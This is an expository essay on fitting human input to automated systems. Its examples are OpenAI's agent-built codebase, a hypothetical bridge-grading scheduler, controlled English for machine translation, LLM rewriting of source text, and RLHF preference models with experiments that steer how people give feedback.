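# Designing Human Work to Fit Automated Systems Downstream

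## Pipelines with an automated core and people at the edges

A pipeline is a sequence of stages, each of which uses the output of the one before it. In a growing number of workplaces, software carries out the main stage and people do the work that comes before it. A clerk picks diagnosis codes, and a program prices the insurance claim. A volunteer labels photographs, and a classifier learns from the labels. An engineer specifies what a feature should do, and a coding agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files over many steps) builds it. In each case, the person's work has to be correct and also suit the software that receives it.

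The *automated core* is the central stage of such a pipeline, where software does the work without a person handling each case. The software can be as simple as a fixed rule that sorts claims by code. The stage still counts as automated if a supervisor samples one case in fifty afterwards, but not if a supervisor has to approve every case. *Upstream work* is what people produce before the automated core and pass to it, such as a specification, a record, a label or a judgement. An *advisory tool* is software that prompts, checks or suggests while a person works and leaves the final output formally to that person. A spelling checker is a mild example, and a form that proposes a diagnosis code after a few typed words is a stronger one. A form that refuses to submit until the clerk picks a code is, at that point, imposing a requirement rather than advising. The definition includes "formally"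 because a clerk may have every right to overrule the proposed code and still hardly ever do it.

The people around a pipeline can want different things from it. Its designer decides what the automated core accepts, and often what the advisory tool suggests. The person doing the upstream work has to finish the day's work and wants to protect their reputation. The people affected by the result, such as the patient whose claim the program prices, may never see the tool or the record. All of them benefit from a record without mistakes, but their interests differ when a case is unusual. The patient wants the unusual detail written down, but the code list has no code for it. The designer prefers tidy input, and the clerk wants to avoid a query from the billing office.

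### A software project with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an unusually pure case from OpenAI, where a small team built a software product under the rule that no person would write any code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests, documentation, internal tools and configuration of the automated checks. The team began in late August 2025 with an empty repository, the versioned store that holds a project's files. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed code changes). The team started with three engineers and later grew to seven. Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and estimates that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the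 product.

In a Latent Space podcast interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that the first month and a half went ten times slower than if he had worked alone. In his written account, he attributes this more to the agent's environment than to the model, because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed to turn a broad goal into working code. When it failed, the engineers usually looked for the missing tool, rule or document and had Codex write that too, rather than telling it to try harder.

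People worked at the two ends of the process, and software carried each change from description to merged code. People set priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria (the conditions a change must meet to count as done) and validated the outcomes. Engineers could review a pull request before it was merged but didn't have to, and the team moved nearly all of that reviewing to other agents. Most human review came after merging, Lopopolo told Latent Space, though a person still cut the release branch and approved a smoke test, a brief check that the application basically works, before distribution.

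People's work then moved further upstream. According to *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), OpenAI's sequel to the first account, most engineers could manage three to five agent sessions at once before switching between them wore them down. The team responded with Symphony, which assigns an agent to every open ticket on a task board, so that people write tickets and review results. On some teams, the number of merged changes rose sixfold in the first three weeks. A product manager and a designer could now request features without opening the repository. However, engineers could no longer steer an agent while it worked, and the result sometimes missed the goal altogether. A ticket has to include what engineers used to tell the agent along the way, which seems to explain why they still worked directly with agents on ambiguous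 problems and those that call for judgement and experience.

Tibo Sottiaux, who heads Codex at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in a podcast that 龙 summarised for Chinese readers in *Codex主管Tibo*. Sottiaux expects automated review to take over checking for correctness and security, and thinks people should focus on what a change is for and whether it is worth making.

### Putting knowledge where the agents could use it

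An engineer who joins a team learns a great deal that nobody wrote down, but a coding agent works only from its training and the text and files it can reach during a run. Lopopolo writes that whatever the agent cannot access while running "doesn't exist" for it. A decision in a chat thread, a plan in a separate document service or a habit in a senior engineer's head was unavailable to the agent until someone put it into the repository.

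Much of the upstream work therefore consisted of writing down what the engineers already knew. In an example Lopopolo gave Latent Space, an alert goes off because a network call has no timeout, a limit on how long the program waits for a reply. He asks Codex to add the timeout and to change the reliability document to require one for every network call, including those in later code. One of the interviewers warned that a rule written after a single incident applies everywhere, including to exceptions its author never considered. Lopopolo replied that the agents' prompts let them push back. That lets an agent object to a reviewer's comment, but it is less clear that it addresses a rule whose exceptions nobody has yet noticed.

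The team first put its instructions in one large file named AGENTS.md, the usual name for guidance that coding agents load at the start of a session. This failed because the file left the agent less room for the task, its rules became outdated, and no program could easily check it. The engineers then cut the file to about a hundred lines that served as a table of contents, and moved the content into a structured directory of design documents, plans, product specifications and quality grades.

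To keep that directory readable, the team used linters (programs that scan files for rule violations) and other automated checks to confirm that the documents were current, cross-linked and correctly structured. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent looked for passages that no longer matched the code and proposed corrections. Other linters enforced rules about which layers of the code could depend on which, how to name things, and how long a file could be. The team wrote the error messages as repair instructions because they would go directly into the agent's working text. Before these rules existed, the engineers had spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand.

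These checks acted mainly on what the agents wrote, and many were enforced rules, so they only loosely resemble an advisory tool. But they show why people build such tools. Once the automated core depends on text in a particular form, someone or something has to keep it in that form, and software does so more cheaply than people. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the document structure made it easy to add material "to steer both the humans and the agents".

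### How far the account can carry

This is OpenAI's account of its own project, which used a product OpenAI sells. *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), an early outside reading by an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. It also finds that the measures OpenAI describes serve the internal quality of the code, and that the account lacks any verification that the product does what it should. The second criticism may be slightly harsh, since OpenAI describes agents launching the application, reproducing a bug and filming the repaired behaviour. But OpenAI reports no defect rates, and no second team built the same product by hand for comparison. The million lines of code and 1,500 merged changes measure volume, and the "tenth of the time" is the team's own estimate.

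Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results carry over to a repository that has not had similar investment, and says the team does not know how well the design of such a codebase holds up over years.

Independent tests give some reason for caution about written guidance in particular. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones, with and without context files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, while developer-supplied files raised it by 2.4 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though the agents followed the instructions in the files. The files also raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20 percent on average.

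Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result over 288 runs with two agents. Success rates stayed between 53 and 59 percent whether the agent had no guidance, the whole file or a set of pages to consult. Khatri attributed the near misses to engineering errors, not missing facts. The study is small, and Khatri calculated that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. A suggestive exception came from one repository, where the file warned that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it.

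Both studies undercut the simplest reading of OpenAI's account, that a machine does better work once a team writes its knowledge into a file. They don't refute the account itself, because they tested guidance added to ordinary repositories and scored the outcome by whether tests passed. Lopopolo's team shaped an entire repository around its agents and cared about standards that such tests don't measure.

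Böckeler's later article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), observes that no check can establish correctness if the person never clearly specified what they wanted. An automated core can repair many faults in its own output, but it has far less information to work with when the fault is in the request.

### The bridge inspectors

OpenAI's engineers both designed their pipeline and supplied its input, and many of the product's users were their colleagues. An engineer who disliked a rule could change it the same afternoon. Most people who supply input to an automated core don't have that power, as a simpler, invented case illustrates.

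At each bridge, a road authority's inspector writes a report and grades the severity of the damage from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). As the inspector types, an advisory tool suggests wording and a grade, both of which the inspector may change before signing the report. The report then goes to an automated scheduler, which sends a repair crew wherever the grade is 4 or above, without anyone else reading the report first.

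The parts of the invented example have real counterparts. According to *BridgeEQA* (2025), inspectors in the United States visit public highway bridges longer than 20 feet at least every two years and rate their condition from 0 to 9, which helps to prioritise maintenance. The guidelines leave much to the inspector's judgement, and experts typically agree to within one point. A one-point difference can still matter when there is a cut-off. On the invented scale, if one inspector gives a bridge a 3 and another gives it a 4, a crew would be sent for only one of those ratings.

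Japan inspects its roughly 730,000 highway bridges every five years, and engineers there also differ in the ratings they assign. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (Yasuno, 2026) addresses this by having a model, instead of the engineer, describe the damage in each new photograph. The model is trained on up to 4,000 pairs of photographs and inspection notes, and a fixed set of rules turns its description into one of five levels of repair priority. Yasuno adds that automated maintenance schedulers need input of this kind. In the invented case, the inspector remains the author and the software only advises, which makes it harder to say who decided.

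Suppose an inspector finds a rust-stained crack beside a bearing, one of the supports under the bridge deck. The tool suggests a grade of 3 based on the typed description. But the inspector also felt the deck jolt as a lorry crossed, and thinks the grade should be 4. The form has no field for the jolt. The authority wants uniform grades and a predictable repair budget. The inspector has six more bridges to visit, and would have to explain why a crew was sent if it found nothing to mend. Drivers want the bearing fixed if it is failing, but fixing it may mean that drivers on another bridge wait longer for a repair.

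An inspector's report can be accurate and still be incompatible with the scheduler. A careful inspector might enter a 3 and add that someone should come back within a month, but the scheduler uses only the number, so the added sentence has no effect. To be compatible, a person's output must be something the automated core can read, interpret as the person meant, and use without breaking the core's assumptions.

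The rules allow the inspector to disagree with the grade the tool proposes. But if every change requires a second form and prompts a call from the office, the inspector may accept a proposed 3 even when they know it is wrong, and the tool then in effect decides the grade.

The inspector might not know whether the tool had changed the grade, because the 3 was on the screen before the inspector had settled on a number. Someone who felt the jolt, hesitated and signed for a 3 could leave quite sure of having graded the bridge unaided.

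## What makes human output compatible, and what conformity costs

The careful inspector's report failed because the scheduler used only the number, not the sentence beside it. Other reports fail for different reasons, which call for different repairs. The output's format, its meaning, the statistical assumptions behind its use, and its timing and volume all have to fit the system that receives it. A report can meet any one of these requirements and still fail the others.

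### Testing a bridge report

Format is the easiest requirement to check. The scheduler accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it can process a 3 but not "3–4" or "moderate". Checking this requires no knowledge of bridges, so a program can do it. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI similarly required its coding agent to check the shape of data at the point of entry, so that it didn't write code based on a guess about that shape.

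Meaning is harder to match than format. Suppose an inspector has just moved from an authority where 1 meant the worst damage to one where it means negligible damage. The inspector finds a bearing close to failure and enters a 1. The form accepts it because 1 is a permitted grade, and the scheduler files the bridge among those with negligible damage. A format error usually stops the process, so someone notices, but this one lets the process continue and no crew goes out to the bridge.

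One safeguard is to show people how the machine has interpreted their input before it acts. *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) includes this in "specification alignment": users should be able to state what they want, verify the system's interpretation and correct it. In the paper's example, a user asks for a to-do app, and the system lists the programming language and features it will use. The bridge form could do the same with a line above the signature: "Grade 1: negligible damage, no crew."

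Statistical assumptions are about how the person arrived at the output. Suppose two inspectors grade each major bridge, and the scheduler treats their agreement as a sign that the grade is reliable. That works if they judged independently. If the advisory tool proposed a 3 to both and both accepted it, their agreement is weak evidence about the bridge, even though each 3 is in the right format and both inspectors understand the scale. Algorithms that learn from human preferences similarly depend on a model of how people choose.

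Timing and volume also affect whether human output is compatible. If a scheduler assigns the week's crews on Monday night, even a faultless report filed on Tuesday arrives too late. Three hundred reports on the last day of the quarter may be more than the crews can handle. In Lopopolo's project, Codex produced changes faster than people could test them. The team gave the agent access to the application's screens, logs and performance figures so that it could do more of the testing, and let few checks hold up a change. Lopopolo argues that this made sense because mistakes were easy to correct and waiting held up too much work, but adds that it would be irresponsible where output is low. A bridge authority should be wary of copying this approach, since a missed repair can be very expensive to correct.

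### Writing English for a translation machine

Technical writers have been fitting their work to software for decades. A controlled language is a natural language with explicit restrictions on vocabulary, grammar and style, and companies have used controlled languages to make manuals easier for machines to translate. Hayes, Maxwell and Schmandt (1996), in *Controlled English Advantages for Translated and Original English Documents*, describe one that their firm helped to develop for the heavy-equipment maker Caterpillar. Caterpillar produced more than 100,000 new pages of documentation a year and wanted translations into as many as 35 languages. About 150 authors, all in one building, wrote the English.

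The translation system, KANT, needed sentences with as little ambiguity as possible, and *Controlled Language for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Mitamura, 1999) sets out the rules for writing them. Wherever possible, a word had one meaning for each part of speech. Authors wrote "start" instead of "turn on", because the "on" might be a preposition. They kept relative pronouns that ordinary English lets a writer omit, as in "the pumps that are mounted to the pump drive". The guidelines encouraged them to repeat the preposition in a phrase like "piece of glass and metal", which otherwise leaves it unclear whether the metal is also in pieces. The vocabulary was large, at about 70,000 terms. Mitamura explains that a very small vocabulary can force authors to write long, convoluted sentences to express anything complicated.

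ClearCheck, an interactive checker, flagged words outside the approved vocabulary and then analysed each sentence with the translation system's own grammatical parser. If the parser found no permitted analysis, the author had to rewrite the sentence. If it found several, the checker asked the author to choose. "Clean Filters", for example, could be a heading for filters that are clean or an instruction to clean them. Caterpillar required its authors to conform, so the checker enforced the rules as well as advising on them.

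Because the checker and the translation system shared a parser, the system could analyse any sentence that passed, but it could still get the meaning wrong. Mitamura's team found this with the phrase "left and right sides", by which the author means the left side and the right side. The controlled grammar didn't permit that construction, but "left" can also be a noun, so the parser found a permitted reading in which "left" is one thing and "right sides" are another. The phrase passed the checker and the system translated the wrong reading, which is the same failure as the newly arrived inspector's 1.

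Mitamura reports that on a test set of about 750 sentences, the restricted vocabulary and grammar, together with the writers' choices, cut the average number of grammatical analyses per sentence from 27.0 to 1.04. But the count doesn't show whether the remaining analysis is the one the writer meant.

### What the rules gained

Aikawa, Schwartz and colleagues (2007), in *Impact of Controlled Language on Translation Quality and Post-editing*, tested how following writing rules affects machine translation. They took 520 English sentences from Microsoft's technical documents and prepared two versions of each, one that broke a rule from one of 21 categories and one that followed it. Microsoft's statistical system translated both versions into Arabic, Chinese, Dutch and French, and three raters scored each translation from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (perfect). Following the rules raised the average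 score in every language, most in French (from 2.385 to 2.609) and least in Dutch (from 2.355 to 2.453). All four gains were statistically significant but smaller than a quarter of a point. Editors also changed less of the text in every language except Arabic. The study didn't record how long the editing took.

The rules that mattered most across languages were those against slang, misspellings and wrong capitals. The system had been trained on Microsoft's own technical documents and had trouble with text that didn't resemble them. It translated "gotchas" literally into Chinese, translated "wrap up" into French as packing something, and left the misspelt "arguements" untranslated. A human reader would have understood all three, so the problem was the system's statistical assumptions about the text it would receive.

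Microsoft's writers complained that they couldn't remember every rule and asked for the shortest list that would still help. *How Portable are Controlled Languages Rules?* (O'Brien and Roturier, 2007) offers some support for a short list. It compared two studies of English-to-German translation that used different systems and different measures of success. In both studies, substantial harm came from misspellings, faulty punctuation, sentences of more than 25 words, and pronouns with nothing in the sentence to refer to. Requiring "in order to" for statements of purpose made no difference in either. The evidence for individual rules is thin, since each study contained only three long sentences.

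Marzouk (2021), in *An in-depth analysis of the individual impact of controlled language rules*, tested nine German writing rules on 216 sentences and five translation systems, using translations made in late 2016. The rules cut errors by 23.5 percent overall, but only four of the nine clearly helped, and three did harm, including the widely recommended rule against the passive voice. Google Translate, the only neural system tested, hardly needed any of the rules. Depending on the rule, it translated between 71 and 96 percent of the sentences without error both before and after they were rewritten. Marzouk concludes that these nine rules are no longer necessary for neural translation. A company that switched to neural translation but kept enforcing them would be making its writers follow rules meant for a system it no longer used.

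Conforming makes writers' work slower and harder. Marzouk lists extra time, interrupted writing, less room for creativity, and rules that are hard to apply for an engineer with little linguistic training. Hayes and colleagues report a "significant productivity hit" for Caterpillar's authors, which the company considered acceptable. They explain that other companies hesitated because the marketing department often pays for translation, so the technical writers would do the extra work while another department's budget benefited.

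### Letting a model rewrite the source

Mitamura hoped that a machine would rewrite ordinary prose into controlled language, so that the author would only have to confirm that the meaning was unchanged. Language models can now do the rewriting, but checking the meaning has received less attention.

Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, tested 21 ways of rewriting English before translation. Asking the model to simplify the text was the most effective general instruction, better than asking it to make the text easier to translate. For translation into German, simplification raised an automatic quality score from 0.898 to 0.907. The score reached 0.922 when a program estimated the quality of both translations of each sentence and used the rewrite only where its estimate was higher, keeping the original for 23 percent of sentences.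 The same tool was used to choose between translations and to score the results, which may overstate the gain, but a second metric also improved.

Rewrites that were easier to translate tended to preserve less of the meaning, with correlations of −0.48 to −0.66 depending on the language. When people compared 30 simplified sentences with their originals, 55 of the 90 ratings said the meaning was "fully" preserved, 27 said "mostly", and 8 were lower. "Mostly" may be good enough for a news story, but in a maintenance manual, losing the word "not" could reverse an instruction.

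Some scores can hide such losses. Ki and Carpuat's measure of translatability compares the translation with the rewritten sentence rather than the original, so a translation can score well even if the rewrite dropped a detail. They therefore also compared the translations with human reference translations, and by that measure most kinds of rewriting no longer appeared to improve them.

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward*, built the comparison with the original into the training. Let *s* be the original sentence, *s′* the rewrite, *M* the translation system, *r* a human reference translation and *Q* an automatic quality score. The rewriting model earns the reward

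Q(s, M(s′), r) − Q(s, M(s), r).

Both terms contain *s*, so a rewrite earns a positive reward only if it leads to a better translation of what the author originally wrote. When Lyu and colleagues instructed a small model to rewrite the text without this training, their main score fell for all six translation systems they tried. After training, the same model's rewrites raised the score for all six, by about 0.3 to 1.1 points on a scale of 100.

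The trained model also learned to leave good sentences alone. In a sentence mocking Donald Trump as an "infantilised diaper king", it changed only the British spelling. A much larger model toned the phrase down to "childish" when instructed to simplify, and when instructed to paraphrase, it added "a whimsical touch" that the author never mentioned. The translation system then included this addition in its translation. Lyu and colleagues evaluated the translations only with automatic scores, not human judges, so the small average gains are less persuasive than the examples of failed rewrites.

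Hidden rewriting also makes it harder for people to learn from seeing what their own words do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people wrote prompts to reproduce a target image, with at least ten attempts each. Some used the image generator DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3, which produced closer matches. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 and found that the better model accounted for 51 percent of the improvement and people's adjustments to their prompts for the other 49 percent. For a third group, a language model silently rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, and 58 percent of the improvement disappeared. A current model might well rewrite prompts better than the one used in this December 2023 experiment, but a person who doesn't know about the rewriting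 still can't tell whether a bad picture came from their words or the model's.

### What a grade of 3 leaves out

A grade is designed to leave out most of what a description says, so it loses more than a rewritten sentence may lose by accident. Suppose the inspector reports, "Grade 3. The crack has grown since spring." The scheduler uses only the grade, so it sends nobody despite the crack's growth.

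Information theory puts a limit on what the 3 can convey. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A five-point grade carries at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, and carries that much only if all five grades are equally common. If half of all bridges get a 3, a fifth get a 2, a fifth get a 4, and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5, the average falls to about 1.9 bits. The scheduler checks only whether the grade is at least 4, which is true of a quarter of these bridges, so the answer carries about 0.8 bits.

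No later stage can recover what the grade left out. Let *X* be the state of the bridge, *G* the grade and *D* any decision that a program computes from the grade alone. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

I(X; D) ≤ I(X; G) ≤ log₂(5),

where *I* is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. A cleverer scheduler doesn't help, because two bridges with the same grade look identical to it. The word "alone" matters, though. A scheduler that also had photographs from the spring could detect the growth from those.

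The practical loss can be large even when the number of bits is small, because bits measure how finely a message distinguishes between cases, not how much those distinctions matter. If ten of a hundred bridges with a grade of 3 have a growing crack, the authority can't tell from the grades which ten they are. It can send nobody and miss all ten, or send a crew to every bridge and make ninety needless trips. If it picks ten bridges at random, it will find one growing crack on average. A yes-or-no field for growth would add less than half a bit per report, yet it would identify all ten if the inspectors filled it in correctly.

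The inspector could get a crew sent by entering a 4. That may save the bridge, but the record now describes severe damage where there was a moderate crack that was getting worse. If a colleague honestly enters a 3 the next year, the authority's figures will show a crack that healed by itself. Anyone who uses those figures to estimate how fast bridges deteriorate will get the wrong answer.

Doctors face a similar choice. According to *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, many British general practitioners summarise a consultation with a single code. They may then add text to record complexity, uncertainty, severity or how the situation is changing, all of which may be lost to researchers who receive only the codes. *Natural language processing for disease phenotyping in UK primary care records*, a pilot study of heart attacks and deaths, found many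 *suspected* conditions in the free text, because the clinical system had no structured way to record a suspicion. To include a suspicion in the coded data, a doctor would have had to enter a disease that the patient might not have. Some official records lose more, because software removes whole lines of reasoning.

### What conformity gives back

Free text is not always better. Caterpillar's rules were meant for a machine, but they seem to have helped people too. Hayes and colleagues showed two American Caterpillar dealers old and new versions of the same documents, and the dealers preferred the controlled English. They found the shorter sentences easier to understand. They also liked the absence of pronouns, because they mostly skimmed the manuals and could understand each sentence without reading the one before it. Two dealers are a very small sample, and the people reporting their views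 had helped to build the system, but the dealers' reasons are believable.

A form can also draw out information that free text would have omitted. If an inspector's written description of a crack doesn't mention growth, the crack may be stable, or the inspector may not have compared it with the last report. A compulsory question with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown" distinguishes these cases and reminds the inspector to check.

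A shared scale also makes bridges easier to compare. An authority with a thousand bridges and forty crews has to rank the bridges, and it can't do that fairly from a thousand essays, because the inspectors who write most vividly would get the most crews. A scale removes differences in style and temperament along with useful detail, which helps drivers on bridges with terse inspectors. This benefit depends on inspectors using the scale in the same way, so the inspector who enters a 4 to summon a crew also distorts the ranking of other bridges.

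### Adapting the person, the machine or neither

Training people to conform makes most sense when one piece of writing serves many uses. Caterpillar's authors resolved an ambiguity once, and every translation benefited. Mitamura adds that the approach works best in a narrow technical field, with a checker and well-trained authors who write this way every day. Training also makes sense when only the author has the missing information, since no downstream engineering can establish whether "Clean Filters" was an instruction. The case for training is weak when people use a system only twice a year, or when the next version of the machine will make the training obsolete.

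When many people keep running into the same limitation, it is usually better to change the machine. If inspectors often write that a crack is growing, the authority should add a field for growth and have the scheduler use it. The authority pays for this once, and inspectors no longer spend time on a workaround in every report. The change can still be too expensive to make. Hayes and colleagues found that no other company they dealt with had enough documentation to justify a system like Caterpillar's. For Diebold, they replaced the automated core with human translators who used software aids. The translators could handle more varied English, so the writing rules could be looser, and the designers still expected translation costs to fall by about 25 percent.

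A translator between the person and the machine suits cases where neither can easily change, such as when the public writes as it likes and the system belongs to another company. The experiments with rewriting suggest that the translator should leave adequate input alone, that its designers should judge it against the original rather than its own version, and that the author should see the result. A model that converts "the crack has grown since spring" into a grade needs particular care, because the converted grade will look exactly like one the inspector chose.

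Keeping the original beside the structured version is the best protection against losses that nobody foresaw. The inspector who felt the deck jolt had no field to record it in, and adding a field for cracks wouldn't have helped. Storing the originals is cheap, but reading them takes a lot of work. *Optimising the use of electronic health records*, a study of rheumatoid arthritis in British primary care, concluded that free text usefully supplements the codes, but that examining all of it requires a lot of researchers' time and anonymisation work. Language models can do much of the reading, though the privacy problem remains.

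Someone also has to act on the text. The bridge authority could sensibly keep the five grades for ranking, store every remark, and have software send an engineer any report whose remarks suggest more urgency than its grade. The inspector could then honestly enter a 3, and the sentence about the crack would still reach someone who could send a crew.

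## Shaping human feedback to fit the algorithm that learns from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains software on people's judgements of its behaviour, and AI companies use it to tune their language models. The judgements are the upstream work, and the learning algorithm is the automated core. The algorithm's designers have to write their assumptions about how people judge as a formula, whereas the designers of a bridge scheduler can leave their assumptions about inspectors unstated. Researchers can therefore measure how closely people match the formula.

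### Learning a reward from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each step. It is hard to write one that captures what people want, so RLHF estimates it from their choices. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

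−Σ log P(chosen ≻ rejected | r̂),

where *r̂* is a candidate reward function, the sum runs over all recorded choices, and *P* is the probability that someone with those values would choose as this person did.

The algorithm needs a formula for *P* to compute the sum. Researchers call this formula a preference model, and it describes how people choose based on what they value. The algorithm receives only the choices, so if the preference model is wrong, the algorithm infers the wrong values from them.

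The most common preference model uses the *partial return*, the total reward within a clip:

P(A ≻ B) = logistic(Σ_A r − Σ_B r).

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the difference between two clips' totals into a probability. Clips with equal totals each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a large difference makes one choice nearly certain.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. Let *V\*(s)* be the total reward to expect from situation *s* if every later decision is the best one. Let *Q\*(s, a)* be the total to expect after first taking action *a* and deciding perfectly from then on. The difference is what the action costs, and it is zero for the best action. Summed over a clip,

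regret(A) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)], and P(A ≻ B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

### Two coins and a goal

A driving game from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how the models' predictions can differ. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, and coins disappear once collected. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects none.

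Clip A has a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1, and clip B has −3. The partial-return model therefore gives clip A a probability of logistic(2), or 88 percent, of being preferred.

Regret also depends on where the van ends up. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44. After clip B the van can still finish with 44, so the regret is 0. After clip A the van is nine moves from the goal and can finish with at most −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, so the regret is 4. The regret model gives clip A a probability of logistic(−4), or 2 percent.

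Most people would presumably pick clip B. Both clips contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so their partial returns differ only by the coins. Unless it treats the choice as a mistake, an algorithm that assumes people choose by partial return has to infer that coins are bad, although the person has nothing against them.

Partial return has a second weakness. If all clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every move changes both clips' totals equally, so an algorithm can't detect this error from people's choices. If it overestimated each move by 2 points, it would reward the van for moving, and the van would do best to drive around for ever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices made according to regret are enough to identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, and that partial return lacks this guarantee in several settings.

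The regret model makes its own demanding assumption that people can recognise the best decision when they see it. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than the luck involved. Someone who prefers a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket to one of a person sensibly keeping their money would be giving misleading feedback.

### What people compare behaviour with

Untrained people's choices fit the regret model better than the partial return model. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked three groups "Which path do you prefer?", regret correctly predicted 69 to 73 percent of choices and partial return 54 to 60 percent.

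People may also judge a learner's behaviour against what it usually does rather than the best it could do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

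Workers gave the first step of that route average feedback of 9.8 if their dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had been passable all along, and −10.8 if it had behaved well. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward would learn from the first group that the step is good and from the other two that it is bad.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, the value of an action minus the value expected from the learner's current behaviour. This explains why praise fades as a dog improves. It doesn't fully explain the middle group, since a dog that keeps behaving the same way should get a rating near zero. Perhaps those workers were losing patience.

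The same effect may account for some apparently careless feedback. In the experiments behind *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people rated programs playing three games, and nearly identical stretches of play received very different ratings at different times. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but raters whose standards shift with the program's skill would also produce some of it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that a signal measured against the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward.

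MacGlashan's team responded by designing an algorithm, COACH, for feedback that depends on the learner's current behaviour, and used it to teach a robot five behaviours. Hatgis-Kessell's team instead tried to change how people give feedback.

### Three ways to make people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants a delivery game with the same rewards as the driving example, but added penalties for rough roads and roadblocks and a 50-point loss for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers tried to get some participants to judge the clips by partial return and others by regret, and compared both groups with a control group.

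In the first experiment, the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without any instruction to use it. This was a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function and would not need human feedback.

In the second, participants learned to calculate the quantity, practised with corrections and were told how not to choose. The final question also named the quantity, for example "which path has the highest score so far?", so by then they were doing arithmetic more than stating a preference.

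The third experiment changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage preferences based on partial return, and asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage preferences based on regret.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (changed / control) | Choices matching the target (control → changed) | Learned reward |
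|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
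| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

The display produced statistically significant shifts towards both models, as did the training when people stayed with the same game. Rewording the question produced a significant shift only towards partial return. The significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, but in the smaller experiments each person supplied about fifty of them, so the results are probably less certain than they look. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment.

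To judge the learned reward, the researchers trained the algorithm on subsets of the choices and counted how often the resulting van drove almost perfectly. The one clear failure involved people trained in partial return. They followed that model much more closely than the control group did, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from their choices. The likely reason is the model's weakness with equally long clips, which kept it from recovering the reward from the clips people saw. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the goal early.

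Training in only one of the two models carried over to a new game. After learning in the delivery game, participants moved to a space game with a different map and different rewards. Partial-return training still had a strong effect there, but regret training had none. The researchers suspect fatigue, because calculating regret is harder. But the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), against 1.2 for the partial-return group. Lower skill may be a better explanation, since the regret group rated its skill at the calculation at 4.6 out of 7, against 6.0 for the partial-return group. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already matched regret in 73 percent of cases.

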